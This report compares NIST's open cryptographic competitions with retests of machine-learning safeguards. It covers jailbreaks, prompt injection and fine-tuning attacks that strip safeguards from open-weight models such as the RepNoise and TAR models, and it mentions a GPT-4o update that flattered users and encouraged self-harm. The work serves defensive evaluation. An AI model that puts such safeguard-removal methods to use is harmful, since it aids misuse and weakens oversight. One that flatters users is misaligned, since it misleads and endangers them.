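# Open attack competitions for testing tamper-resistant model weights

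## Open-weight models, tamper resistance and public cryptographic competitions

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. Developers usually train safeguards into such a model before publishing it, for example so that it refuses harmful requests or lacks the knowledge needed to answer them. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives when someone with the weights deliberately alters them. Several research groups have published methods that they say provide it. Cryptographers have long dealt with similar claims that a design can't be defeated. One way they test these claims is through open competitions, in which designers publish their proposals and anyone may try to break them before the public has to rely on them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs such competitions. An attack competition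 for model weights would test AI safeguards in a similar way.

### What changes when the weights are public

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with a user's text to produce a reply. Training sets the weights. At each step, the training software measures the error L of the model's output on some examples and moves the weights θ slightly in the direction that reduces it, so that θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the size of the step. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on the risks of general-purpose AI. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a finished model with new examples, and it costs far less. Developers use it to adapt a model to legal drafting, for example, or to a language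 with few speakers. But anyone who holds the weights can choose the examples, and therefore L, so the same procedure can teach a model to take medical notes or to comply with dangerous requests.

This matters less with a closed model, which users can reach only through the developer's service. The developer can see who is using the model and for what, and can restrict or withdraw it, as the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes in its definition of the term. The developer can also filter inputs and outputs. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain why these controls stop working after an open release. A developer can ship a filter alongside the weights, but users who run the model on their own machines can switch it off. The developer also can't check users' identities or watch for misuse, because the traffic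 never passes through its servers.

Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had over three million monthly downloads when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can delete their copies of a model, which deters casual users, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies.

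That leaves the safeguards inside the weights, and fine-tuning changes the weights. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, resisted hostile prompts fairly well. People still removed its safeguards with a little fine-tuning, within about a week of its release, as Mazeika (2024) recalls in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Some closed models have a similar weakness because their developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but public weights make the removal far cheaper and also irreversible, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

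How much this matters depends on what the models can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, reported that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* put the lag at only several months.

### Refusal, missing knowledge, and two ways to lose them

One safeguard is to train a model to refuse certain requests, which leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Developers mostly do this by fine-tuning, so it is not very surprising that more fine-tuning can undo it. The alternative is to remove the knowledge, either by filtering it out of the training data or by "unlearning", a further stage of training meant to erase what the model has already learned.

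An attacker can defeat a refusal just by changing how the model responds, since the answer is still in the weights, but if the knowledge has really been removed, the attacker has to teach the model the subject again, which takes suitable data and more training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that methods described as unlearning often leave the information in a form that is easy to recover. Filtering the training data seems to work better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that it prevents harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defenses added after training, though it may also weaken some useful abilities. Even a model that lacks the knowledge may be able to work from a document the user gives it, and neither kind of fine-tuning test would reveal this.

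The two safeguards also need different measurements. Researchers test refusal by counting how many harmful requests the model fulfils. They test missing knowledge with an exam, often multiple-choice, on which a successful defense keeps the model's score close to random guessing. Mazeika and his co-authors, who built one of the better-known defenses, treated the two as separate problems and reported separate results. A competition would have to do the same, or at least make each entrant declare which safeguard it is defending.

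Safeguards can also disappear by accident. Casper and colleagues cite work showing that harmless fine-tuning can bring out harmful behavior in a model that was fairly safe when released. A firm that adapts a model for customer service might weaken its refusals without noticing. Qi and colleagues call this the average-case safety problem and distinguish it from the worst-case security problem, in which the developer wants to stop any adversary from removing the safeguard. A tester can measure the average case by sampling ordinary uses and reporting how often the safeguard survives. Attack competitions test the worst case, where the average is irrelevant because one competent attacker who succeeds can share the altered model with everyone else. A defense that does well in the average case may give no protection against such an attacker.

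Fine-tuning is only one way to tamper with weights. Mazeika's definition of a tampering attack covers any edit to the weights that defeats a safeguard, and Casper and colleagues list several other methods, including deleting parts of the network, merging it with another model and storing its numbers at lower precision. Most published work, however, deals with fine-tuning. A "fine-tuning defense" is a method applied before release that is supposed to make harmful fine-tuning fail or require more resources.

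### The defender moves first, and only once

The developer chooses a defense, applies it and publishes the weights, and after that can do nothing more to protect them. The attacker starts with the finished model and often a paper explaining how the defense works, and can privately try one attack after another for as long as money and patience allow. An attack chosen after studying the defense is called an adaptive attack. The operator of a closed model can respond to attacks it detects, but the publisher of an open model may never hear about them. A technique invented next year will also work on weights published this year.

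Some developers therefore attack their own models before committing to a release. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described fine-tuning its gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, in order to estimate the worst-case risks. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study of the company's Inkling models with the same purpose, alongside tests by four outside organizations. Such testing is much better than none, but it is uncommon. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported such tests before release. In these studies, the developer also usually picks the attacks, decides when to stop trying, and then decides whether to release the model.

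A little notation helps to show why even an honest and energetic tester has trouble here. Let B be the attack budget, meaning the compute, data, time and number of attempts that an attacker may use, and let A(B) be the set of all attacks that fit within it. An attack a turns the published weights θ into a(θ). Let H measure how much harmful ability or compliance the result shows, and G its general ability. A claim of tamper resistance then has roughly this form:

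H(a(θ)) ≤ τ for every attack a in A(B) with G(θ) − G(a(θ)) ≤ δ.

Here τ is the level of harm at which the defense counts as having failed. The capability bound, δ, is the largest loss of general ability an attacked model may show for the attack to count as a success. Without this bound, an attacker could win with a model that no longer refuses requests but is too damaged to carry them out.

The claim covers every attack in A(B), but a tester can run only some of them, and the worst result among those is a lower bound on the worst result overall. One success within the budget refutes the claim. Failed attacks do not establish it, however many there are, and they are reassuring only to the extent that they resemble what a capable attacker would try. Casper and colleagues point out that exhaustive testing would take too much computation, since even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in many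 ways, and that safeguards that resist some kinds of tampering fail against others. When Qi and colleagues re-tested two published defenses, small changes to the original evaluations produced drastically different results.

Worst-case claims can still be useful if they specify what the attacker can do. Qi and colleagues give the example of residential safes, where a TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't mean that the safe is impossible to open, but it is informative because it specifies the attacker, the tools and the time. A fine-tuning defense can probably aim for no more than a similar guarantee, since enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, as Casper and colleagues observe. On that view, it is false to call a model tamper-resistant without specifying the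 attacker's resources. Specifying them gives others a claim they can test by attacking the model.

### How NIST selects an algorithm

NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Its cryptographic standards bind federal agencies outside national security, and much of private industry adopts them voluntarily. They cover several kinds of algorithm. A cipher scrambles data with a secret key so that only someone with the right key can read it. A signer computes a digital signature from a message and a private key, and anyone can then check the signature to confirm who signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines post-quantum cryptography as methods designed to resist attacks from both classical and quantum computers.

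NIST (2016) describes how its competitions typically run. A competition begins with a public discussion of whether a new algorithm is needed and what it should do. NIST then publishes draft criteria, takes comments, and issues a formal call with submission requirements and a schedule. Researchers anywhere in the world may submit designs, and anyone may analyze them and publish the results. Each round is a fixed period of public analysis, after which NIST decides which submissions continue and publishes a report explaining why. As the field narrows, analysts can concentrate on fewer candidates. After the last round, NIST chooses an algorithm and writes a draft standard, which it releases for public comment. It reviews its standards at least every five years.

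NIST runs its competitions in public partly because most of the people best able to break a new design work elsewhere, and a competition gives them a common target. The other reason is trust. NIST works closely with the National Security Agency, and it acknowledges a possible tension between its own mission of promoting strong cryptography and the missions of intelligence and law enforcement agencies. In November 2013, after news reports had raised doubts about its process, NIST announced a review of how it develops standards, which led to the 2016 account. Outsiders can check NIST's decision when the designs, the attacks and the reasons are all public.

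The largest recent example is the search for post-quantum algorithms, which NIST opened in December 2016. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "public, competition-like process". "Competition-like" is accurate because NIST has selected several algorithms over time rather than a single winner. It published the first three standards in August 2024 and chose a further algorithm in March 2025. It is still evaluating additional signature schemes, which entered a third round with *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Moody, Alagic and colleagues, 2026).

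### A process built around hard problems

NIST advises considering a competition when experts have not yet agreed on the best approach, and says competitions work best when a proposal needs a great deal of new analysis. Tamper resistance easily meets both conditions. NIST also warns that competitions are slow and expensive. Its post-quantum process took more than seven years to produce its first standards. Any particular AI model would have become obsolete in that time, so a competition on the same schedule could only test tamper-resistance methods, not particular models.

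A deeper difference is that cryptographers try to support a design with a reduction, a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve an underlying mathematical problem. NIST asks submitters for such proofs but does not require them. The security of ML-KEM, the first post-quantum standard for establishing shared keys, rests mainly on the presumed hardness of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Where a reduction exists, years of failed attempts on the underlying problem count as evidence for the scheme, including attempts by mathematicians who had never heard of it. The presumption of hardness can still be wrong. SIKE, a candidate built on a different kind of problem, reached the fourth round before its own submitters acknowledged that it was insecure. NIST deliberately looks for algorithms that rest on different assumptions,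 so that one mathematical advance cannot break them all.

A fine-tuning defense does not rest on a hardness assumption. Nobody has shown that restoring a refused behavior or erased knowledge would require solving a problem that people have already tried and failed to solve. The evidence for the defense is a list of failed attacks, most of which usually come from its own designers. An organizer could copy NIST's public call, open designs and written reasons more or less as they stand, because these need no mathematics. It is much less clear what should replace the hardness assumption when the organizer has to define a break, compare the strength of two submissions, or decide whether a defense has faced enough attacks for its survival to count as evidence.

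## Why robustness claims in machine-learning papers are often overturned

Machine-learning researchers have about a decade of experience with defenses whose only evidence is a list of failed attacks. Most of that experience concerns attacks on a model's inputs rather than its weights. In four studies published between 2017 and 2025, researchers re-tested 44 defenses and at least partly defeated 42 of them.

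### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Most of the field's testing methods come from work done before 2025 on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but the classifier gets it wrong. Formally, given an image x with the correct label y, a measure of distance D between images, and a small number ε, an altered image x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the classifier gives x′ any label other than y. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within that limit. Testers can try only some of the possible attacks, so the measured figure can be too high but not too low.

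By 2017, many attempts to classify altered images correctly had failed, so researchers were trying to detect and reject those images instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detection methods from seven papers and defeated all ten. Six were much weaker than people had believed, even against an attack that ignored the detector. Against attacks tailored to each detector, five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits. One method caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker was unaware of it, but an attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger.

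*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined all the defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference, except two that came with mathematical proofs and one that assumed an attacker without access to the model. Of the remaining nine, it broke six completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits on the attacker that each paper had set. One defense had a reported accuracy of 32.8% under the strongest attack in its own paper, and the new attack reduced this to zero.

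*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the share of defenses whose authors had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences and broke every one. Most protected no better than no defense at all. The teams behind twelve of the defenses confirmed the results, and the team behind the thirteenth did not reply.

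Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the fact that they broke all of them doesn't tell us how often defenses fail in general. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a broader sample and found somewhat milder problems. They ran a standard set of attacks, AutoAttack, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, without adjusting it to any of them. Robust accuracy was lower than published in all but one case, but the difference exceeded 10% for only 13 models, roughly a quarter of the total.

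### Language models, 2025 and 2026

Language models brought two new kinds of attack on inputs. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, so that it acts against its user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defenses against jailbreaks, prompt injections or both. The original papers had mostly reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The new attacks, which were adapted to each defense and used a lot of computing power, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and none of the twelve was found to be robust. Against one defense, the success rate rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with the adapted ones.

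Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defenses by hand. Between them, the participants succeeded in every scenario. On a subset used to compare people with an automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants, taken together, 100%. With image classifiers, by contrast, simple programs had found attacks far more effectively than people could. The participants' combined result is the right measure for a worst-case claim, because a single successful attack disproves it. Automated attackers may have caught up since the comparison, which dates from October 2025. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker built on a language model that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds and eventually broke every defense that relied on the target model to protect itself.

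### How authors come to overrate their own defenses

The people who test a new defense are usually the people who invented it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask authors who have just finished a defense to change their frame of mind completely and try as hard as they can to break it. That is a lot to ask of anyone, and even authors who manage it get little help from their results. In most of machine learning a programming error makes the results worse, so the researcher goes looking for it. An error in an attack makes the defense look better. Tramèr and colleagues found that one team had tested its defense with a version of a standard attack that lacked one of the usual steps. (The team said it had left the step out on purpose.)

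Many authors also choose the attack before they have a defense to test, reusing a method from an earlier paper or a published list of jailbreak prompts. Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it. Surviving a known attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even if the attack was originally adapted to another defense, as were the attacks that several of the thirteen teams borrowed. Nasr and colleagues think research on language models has regressed in this respect and is now worse than research on image classifiers was ten years earlier. In their tests of one defense that relied on a hidden check, knowledge of the defense helped the attacker, whose success rate was 76% without knowing about the check and 95% with full knowledge of it.

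An overturned robustness claim doesn't always mean that the original paper reported anything false. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) re-tested several jailbreak defenses under harder conditions than any of them had originally faced, and it declines to call its results a correction of the earlier papers. That seems fair if a paper said only that its defense stopped certain attacks, but if it said the defense was robust, a new attack that succeeds within the same limits shows that it was wrong.

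Other evaluations fail because the attack is too weak or stops too early. The paper proposing the defense that fell from 32.8% to zero had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Croce and Hein found that a badly tuned search soon stops improving, so a long run does not show that an attack was strong. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluations still suffer from mismatched models, unverified attack code, and uneven computing budgets. Re-tests of defenses against fine-tuning have also overturned published conclusions, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) points out that the attacker alone decides how long to keep fine-tuning.

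Researchers disagree about what should count as robustness. Athalye and colleagues hold that a defense that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make the model more robust. Nasr and colleagues say much the same about a defense that a cluster of ordinary processors can overcome in a day. By this standard, most defenses against fine-tuning that only increase the time or computation an attack needs would fail, however large the increase looked in the paper. Such a defense might still be worth having if its designers state how much delay it provides, as with a safe rated for 15 minutes.

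A defense can also make attacks harder to find without removing the weakness. In most attacks on image classifiers, the attacker's program repeatedly calculates which small change to the picture would most increase the classifier's error, then makes that change. It calculates this from the gradient, which training also uses to adjust the weights. A defense can make the gradient unreliable, for instance by adding randomness, while all the adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients and found it in seven of the nine defenses they examined. Designers can cause it unintentionally, but it often produces signs. A crude attack may do better than a refined one, or an attacker who is free to change the whole picture may still sometimes fail. An attacker with that freedom should always succeed, so a failure means that something is wrong with the attack.

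Standard tests help with some of these problems but create another. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defense, and by 2022 the public leaderboard RobustBench had used it to score more than 120 models. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard shows each model's AutoAttack result beside its best known accuracy. Both figures are useful, partly because the standard attacks can miss weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues examined four of the defenses that Croce and Hein had tested, and completely broke two that AutoAttack had only partly broken. Once a test is fixed, designers can also tune a defense until it passes, deliberately or not. Nasr and colleagues observe that defenses with nearly perfect results on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

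Publication makes these problems worse, because researchers who break their own defense often have nothing to submit. Suppose that researchers propose 100 defenses, that 5 work, and that the inventors' own tests catch 80% of the other 95. Then 19 broken defenses would be published along with the 5 that work, so about four out of five published defenses would be broken. This can happen without anyone being careless or dishonest. Peer review may not catch broken defenses either, since all thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had passed review at leading conferences.

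Attackers have the same incentive, since a break is easier to publish than a failed attempt. Published results could therefore make defenses look weaker than they are. The best re-tests guard against this bias. Athalye and colleagues examined every eligible defense from one conference, and Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defense they had initially selected.

### The 2019 checklist and what became of it

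*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* tried to improve how defenses are tested. Its nine authors included people known for breaking defenses and people known for building them. The paper asks researchers to state a threat model that defines the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities precisely enough for an experiment to prove their claim wrong. It also asks them to attack their own defense adaptively, assuming the attacker knows exactly how it works, and to release their code and trained model. The request for code and models is partly meant to save labor, since Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defenses as attacking them.

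The checklist also includes many smaller checks on the attack itself. An attack should succeed more often as its limits are relaxed, and eventually every time. Doubling its running time should not improve its results further. It should also work on a control model, which is the same model without the defense, because if it fails there, its failure on the defended model is not evidence that the defense works. Attackers, in turn, are expected to test the claim the paper makes. If a paper claims robustness to changes up to a certain size, an attack that succeeds with larger changes may be useful research, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as a break.

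The checklist came with a warning that its items were "neither necessary nor sufficient", because some useless defenses would probably satisfy all of them and some of the strongest defenses did not. Croce and Hein later found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could end up with a poor evaluation. A checklist can establish that a team ran an adaptive attack, but judging whether the attack was any good takes skill. Tramèr and colleagues describe one team that "seemed to have done everything right" and whose defense they initially expected to survive. On a closer look, they found that the team's attack had been aimed at slightly the wrong goal. Correcting this lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defense and from 55% to 37% in another.

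Some researchers also treated the absence of five warning signs as proof that their defense was sound. Athalye and colleagues had listed these signs of obfuscated gradients but cautioned that the list might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues presented a counterexample, a defense that adds random noise inside the classifier and shows none of the signs. In one of their experiments, the noise appeared to raise accuracy under attack from 65.4% to 70.3%. Against an attack that accounted for the randomness, accuracy was 62.7%, lower than without the noise.

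Researchers disagree about what would work better. Croce and Hein blame the lack of a test that runs reliably without expert adjustment, and tried to supply one. Tramèr and colleagues think no automated tool can be enough, because a strong attack has to be designed for the particular defense. The two positions are compatible if a standard test is used only to eliminate weak defenses, and a competition could use one that way before the human attackers start. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes adaptive evaluation as a prerequisite for credible claims about language-model safety. Reviewers' expectations, at least, have improved, but thirteen defenses failed in 2020 even though nearly all of them had already been evaluated adaptively.

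### Why language models are harder to test

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. With images, ε sets a clear limit on what the attacker may do, and everyone can agree on whether a label is wrong. Someone attacking a language model can type anything, and "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often ask a second language model to judge the answers. These judges make mistakes, and many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when it is useless to an attacker. A defense that includes a filter resembling the judge can also score almost perfectly while missing whatever the judge misses.

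Rando and colleagues consider models that are supposed to resist fine-tuning even harder to evaluate. The attacker can change the model as well as the input. The attacker searches over the weights, which are often a thousand times more numerous than the values in an input, so there are more ways for a misleading gradient to hide a weakness. The tester also has more settings to get wrong. However, open weights make results easier to reproduce, because every attacker can work on an identical copy. Developers of closed models update them without notice, so two teams may be attacking different systems under the same name. Rando and colleagues list reproducibility as a difficulty for jailbreak research but not for research on resistance to fine-tuning.

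Rando and colleagues also consider several objections. One is that the field is not in trouble and has simply moved from toy problems to real ones. Another, which they accept may generally be true, is that new models are visibly harder to attack than their predecessors. But they think that most of the improvement is in the average case and that worst-case security has barely improved. They recommend that researchers who want scientific progress pick narrow, formal problems on which they can measure it. For a competition, this would mean choosing a small claim that attackers can settle over a large one that depends on a disputed definition of "harmful".

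### Claims that held up

The two defenses that survived the 2018 study both used adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples that a program generates for the purpose. The better-known version looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over training images (x, y), of [ max over x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(θ; x′, y) ].

The inner part searches for the permitted change that causes the largest error L, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Because the search happens during training, the attack keeps changing as the model improves. Nasr and colleagues see this as the important difference from the many defenses that are trained on a fixed set of attacks and quickly fail against new ones.

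The claims were also modest. Under attack, the better-known version labeled 47% of small color photographs correctly when each pixel could change by about 3% of its range, and it offered only limited protection against other kinds of change. Athalye and colleagues could not push the figure below what the paper had claimed. The second paper had tested its defense with a strong attack, and so claimed only about 16% when pixels could change by half as much. By contrast, a paper from the same conference that added a further technique to adversarial training reported 80%. The true figure was no more than 30%, so the addition had made the classifier worse. Two years later, Croce and Hein still counted adversarial training among the few approaches that nobody had defeated.

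Certified defenses come with a proof that no change smaller than ε will alter the label of a given image. If the proof is correct, no future attack can overturn it. But according to Carlini and colleagues in 2019, the best uncertified defenses appeared to withstand changes orders of magnitude larger than the proofs covered. The proofs also applied only to the specific images that had been checked. Such a proof needs an exact description of what the attacker may do and what counts as failure. Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defenses for language models while both are missing, so designers of fine-tuning defenses probably can't expect certificates soon.

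Some recent defenses against prompt injection have survived adaptive attacks by relying on software outside the model. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the only one of nine defenses that held was a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it and let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a small preliminary study, reports an attack success rate of 4.2% before the attack was adapted to a defense of this type and 2.6% afterwards. That is encouraging, but under the 2019 checklist, testers should confirm that adaptive attacks do better than all others, and this one did slightly worse. The gap may be noise, or the adaptive attack may have been weak. Because these defenses run outside the model, they would also share the weakness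 of any filter shipped with open weights.

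## What happened when fine-tuning defenses were tested again

The most detailed retest of fine-tuning defenses covers two methods from 2024, RepNoise and TAR. Their designers had published the defended models and said what would count as failure, so other researchers could run the same attacks on the same weights.

### RepNoise and TAR

Each layer of a language model turns the text it receives into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and passes it to the next layer. Safety training usually leaves the representations of harmful text intact. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to destroy the representations themselves. Before release, their method, RepNoise, adjusts the weights to minimize

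L = ℓ_stability + α·ℓ_noise − β·ℓ_ascent.

ℓ_stability is the model's error on harmless text, and keeping it low preserves the model's usefulness. ℓ_noise measures how much the representations of harmful text differ from random noise. ℓ_ascent is the model's error at producing harmful answers, which training increases because the term has a minus sign. The constants α and β set the relative weight of the terms.

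In the paper's main test, fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score of an undefended Llama 2 model from 0.05 to as much as 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1. After the same attacks, the RepNoise model scored between 0.08 and 0.13, and no other defense in the comparison resisted all of them. Rosati and colleagues counted a defense as viable if an attacker would need more training than they had the resources for, and they disclosed that sufficiently aggressive fine-tuning could still defeat RepNoise.

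TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is the defense that Mazeika and his co-authors built. It rehearses attacks during training. The process starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. The training program then repeatedly copies the model, fine-tunes the copy for a few dozen steps as an attacker would, and adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will resist better. Formally, TAR looks for weights θ that solve

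min over θ of λ₁ · [ average over simulated attacks a of L_TR(a(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

L_TR is small when the attacked copy still lacks the restricted knowledge, L_retain is small when the model has kept its other abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two. TAR is based partly on adversarial training, which had held up in the 2018 re-test of image defenses. The image version trains against the worst alteration it can find, while TAR averages over a sample of attacks.

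Mazeika and his co-authors mainly tested whether models lacked dangerous knowledge. They used WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions that serve as less harmful stand-ins for that knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. On the biosecurity questions, the undefended model scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 24.0% before any attack and averaged 31.3% after 28 different fine-tuning attacks, some of them 5,000 steps long. Models defended with the four rival methods all returned to between 57% and 60%. TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning, hostile prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary one.

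The abstract of the TAR paper claims less resistance in its published version than in its preprint. According to the preprint, attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". Mazeika and his co-authors changed "thousands" to "hundreds" in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, and replaced a statement that tamper resistance is "a tractable problem" with one that progress is possible. The claims for RepNoise may have been softened too, since the TAR preprint lists the RepNoise paper under the bolder title *Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs*. The more modest wording is an improvement, but anyone testing a claim needs to know which version to test.

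The preprint also reported that two of the 28 attacks had succeeded. Both used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which typically trains a small set of added weights and takes less computation than changing the whole model. The designers expected that future work could easily fix this.

### The same attacks, run five times

Qi and colleagues downloaded the defended models and repeated the original attacks with the original code. The RepNoise code always presented the training examples in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the shuffling. At two of the three attack strengths, the most successful run left the RepNoise model about as harmful as the undefended one.

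They did the same with three of the attacks on TAR. The original paper had reported two of these as complete failures and one as a partial success, with an exam score of about 45%. This time, for each attack, the best of five runs raised the score above 60%, close to the undefended model's.

The published figures all fell within the range of the new runs, so they weren't wrong, but they were a poor guide to what an attacker who keeps trying could achieve. If an attack works 30% of the time, a tester who runs it once will probably conclude that the defense holds, but an attacker who runs it five times has an 83% chance of at least one success.

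Qi and colleagues then varied other details, still using the kinds of attack that the original papers had considered. Both teams of designers had written their own fine-tuning programs. When Qi and colleagues replaced these with a standard one, the attacks became more consistent and generally more successful. This is a weakness in the original tests, because many attackers would start with the standard program. Small changes to the fine-tuning settings had a similar effect on attacks against TAR, which seems to have worked largely by disrupting the first few steps of fine-tuning. An attack that got past those steps could recover the knowledge. The problem resembles the obfuscated gradients that had misled testers of image classifiers.

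The format of the exam questions also affected scores. Qi and colleagues put the questions to the first published TAR model in its normal chat format, and had people or GPT-4o pick out the answers from the text it wrote. Its score rose from about 25% to more than 45% without fine-tuning. This suggests that the model still had some of the knowledge, but a model without it could do about as well by picking up on patterns in the answer choices. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biosecurity questions. The scores above 60% are harder to explain by such patterns.

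Fine-tuning on unrelated material is a better test of whether a model has lost knowledge, because training on other subjects should not bring lost knowledge back. Fine-tuning on harmless material largely restored both the RepNoise model's harmful answers and the TAR model's biosecurity score. Qi and colleagues therefore advise researchers to be careful about calling such methods "unlearning".

### A second TAR model and its side effects

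After Qi and colleagues tested the first TAR model, its designers independently released a second one. The data meant to preserve harmless knowledge had accidentally included many biology texts, so the designers removed them and retrained the model. At the designers' request, Qi and colleagues used the new model for their main results, including the five-run tests. The correction stopped the exam score from jumping when the question format changed, but the new model often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

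The designers had acknowledged what they called a modest loss of general ability. Qi and colleagues used a wider range of tests and found much larger losses in both versions. Their results, in percent, include the following:

| Test | No defense | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple-choice (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
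| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

The original paper had measured this safeguard's effect on general ability with MMLU, where the score fell by about ten points. On GSM8K, the score fell from 74.4 to below 5 because the models often produced nonsense. The original test may have missed this damage because choosing a letter on a multiple-choice exam takes less coherence than working through a problem. A competition that relied on a single multiple-choice exam could miss similar damage. The bottom row of the table shows a different side effect. TAR was supposed to remove knowledge about biological weapons, but it also made the model more willing to fulfil harmful requests in general.

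Qi and colleagues also object to the way the TAR paper summarized its 28 attacks. Twenty of them applied the same basic method to the same data with different settings, and the headline result was an average over all 28. If the two successful attacks had restored the full 70.5% and the other 26 had scored 25%, the same as guessing, the average would be (26 × 25 + 2 × 70.5) / 28, or about 28%. That would make the defense look effective, even though an attacker would use one of the two attacks that succeed.

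These results don't mean that RepNoise and TAR are unusually bad defenses. Qi and colleagues chose them because both papers defined their threat models clearly, and accept that such methods may still make attacks harder in some cases. Clear claims are easier to refute, so a competition should be careful not to punish designers for making them.

### TamperBench

Retesting two defenses doesn't show how others would perform, and different teams had been using different attacks and scores. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) built a common test and ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defenses. Some of the tampering was harmless fine-tuning, to see whether safeguards would disappear by accident. Most was deliberately harmful fine-tuning, and one kind altered the model's representations while it was running. An automated search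 tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, for 7,560 trials in total. For each combination, it kept the most harmful result among those that had not reduced the model's general ability too much. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing its answer is.

Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but even before any attack, it also lowered the model's score on a test of general ability from about 45% to about 18%. Some of this loss came from the model ignoring the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers. This agrees with what Qi and colleagues found using different tests.

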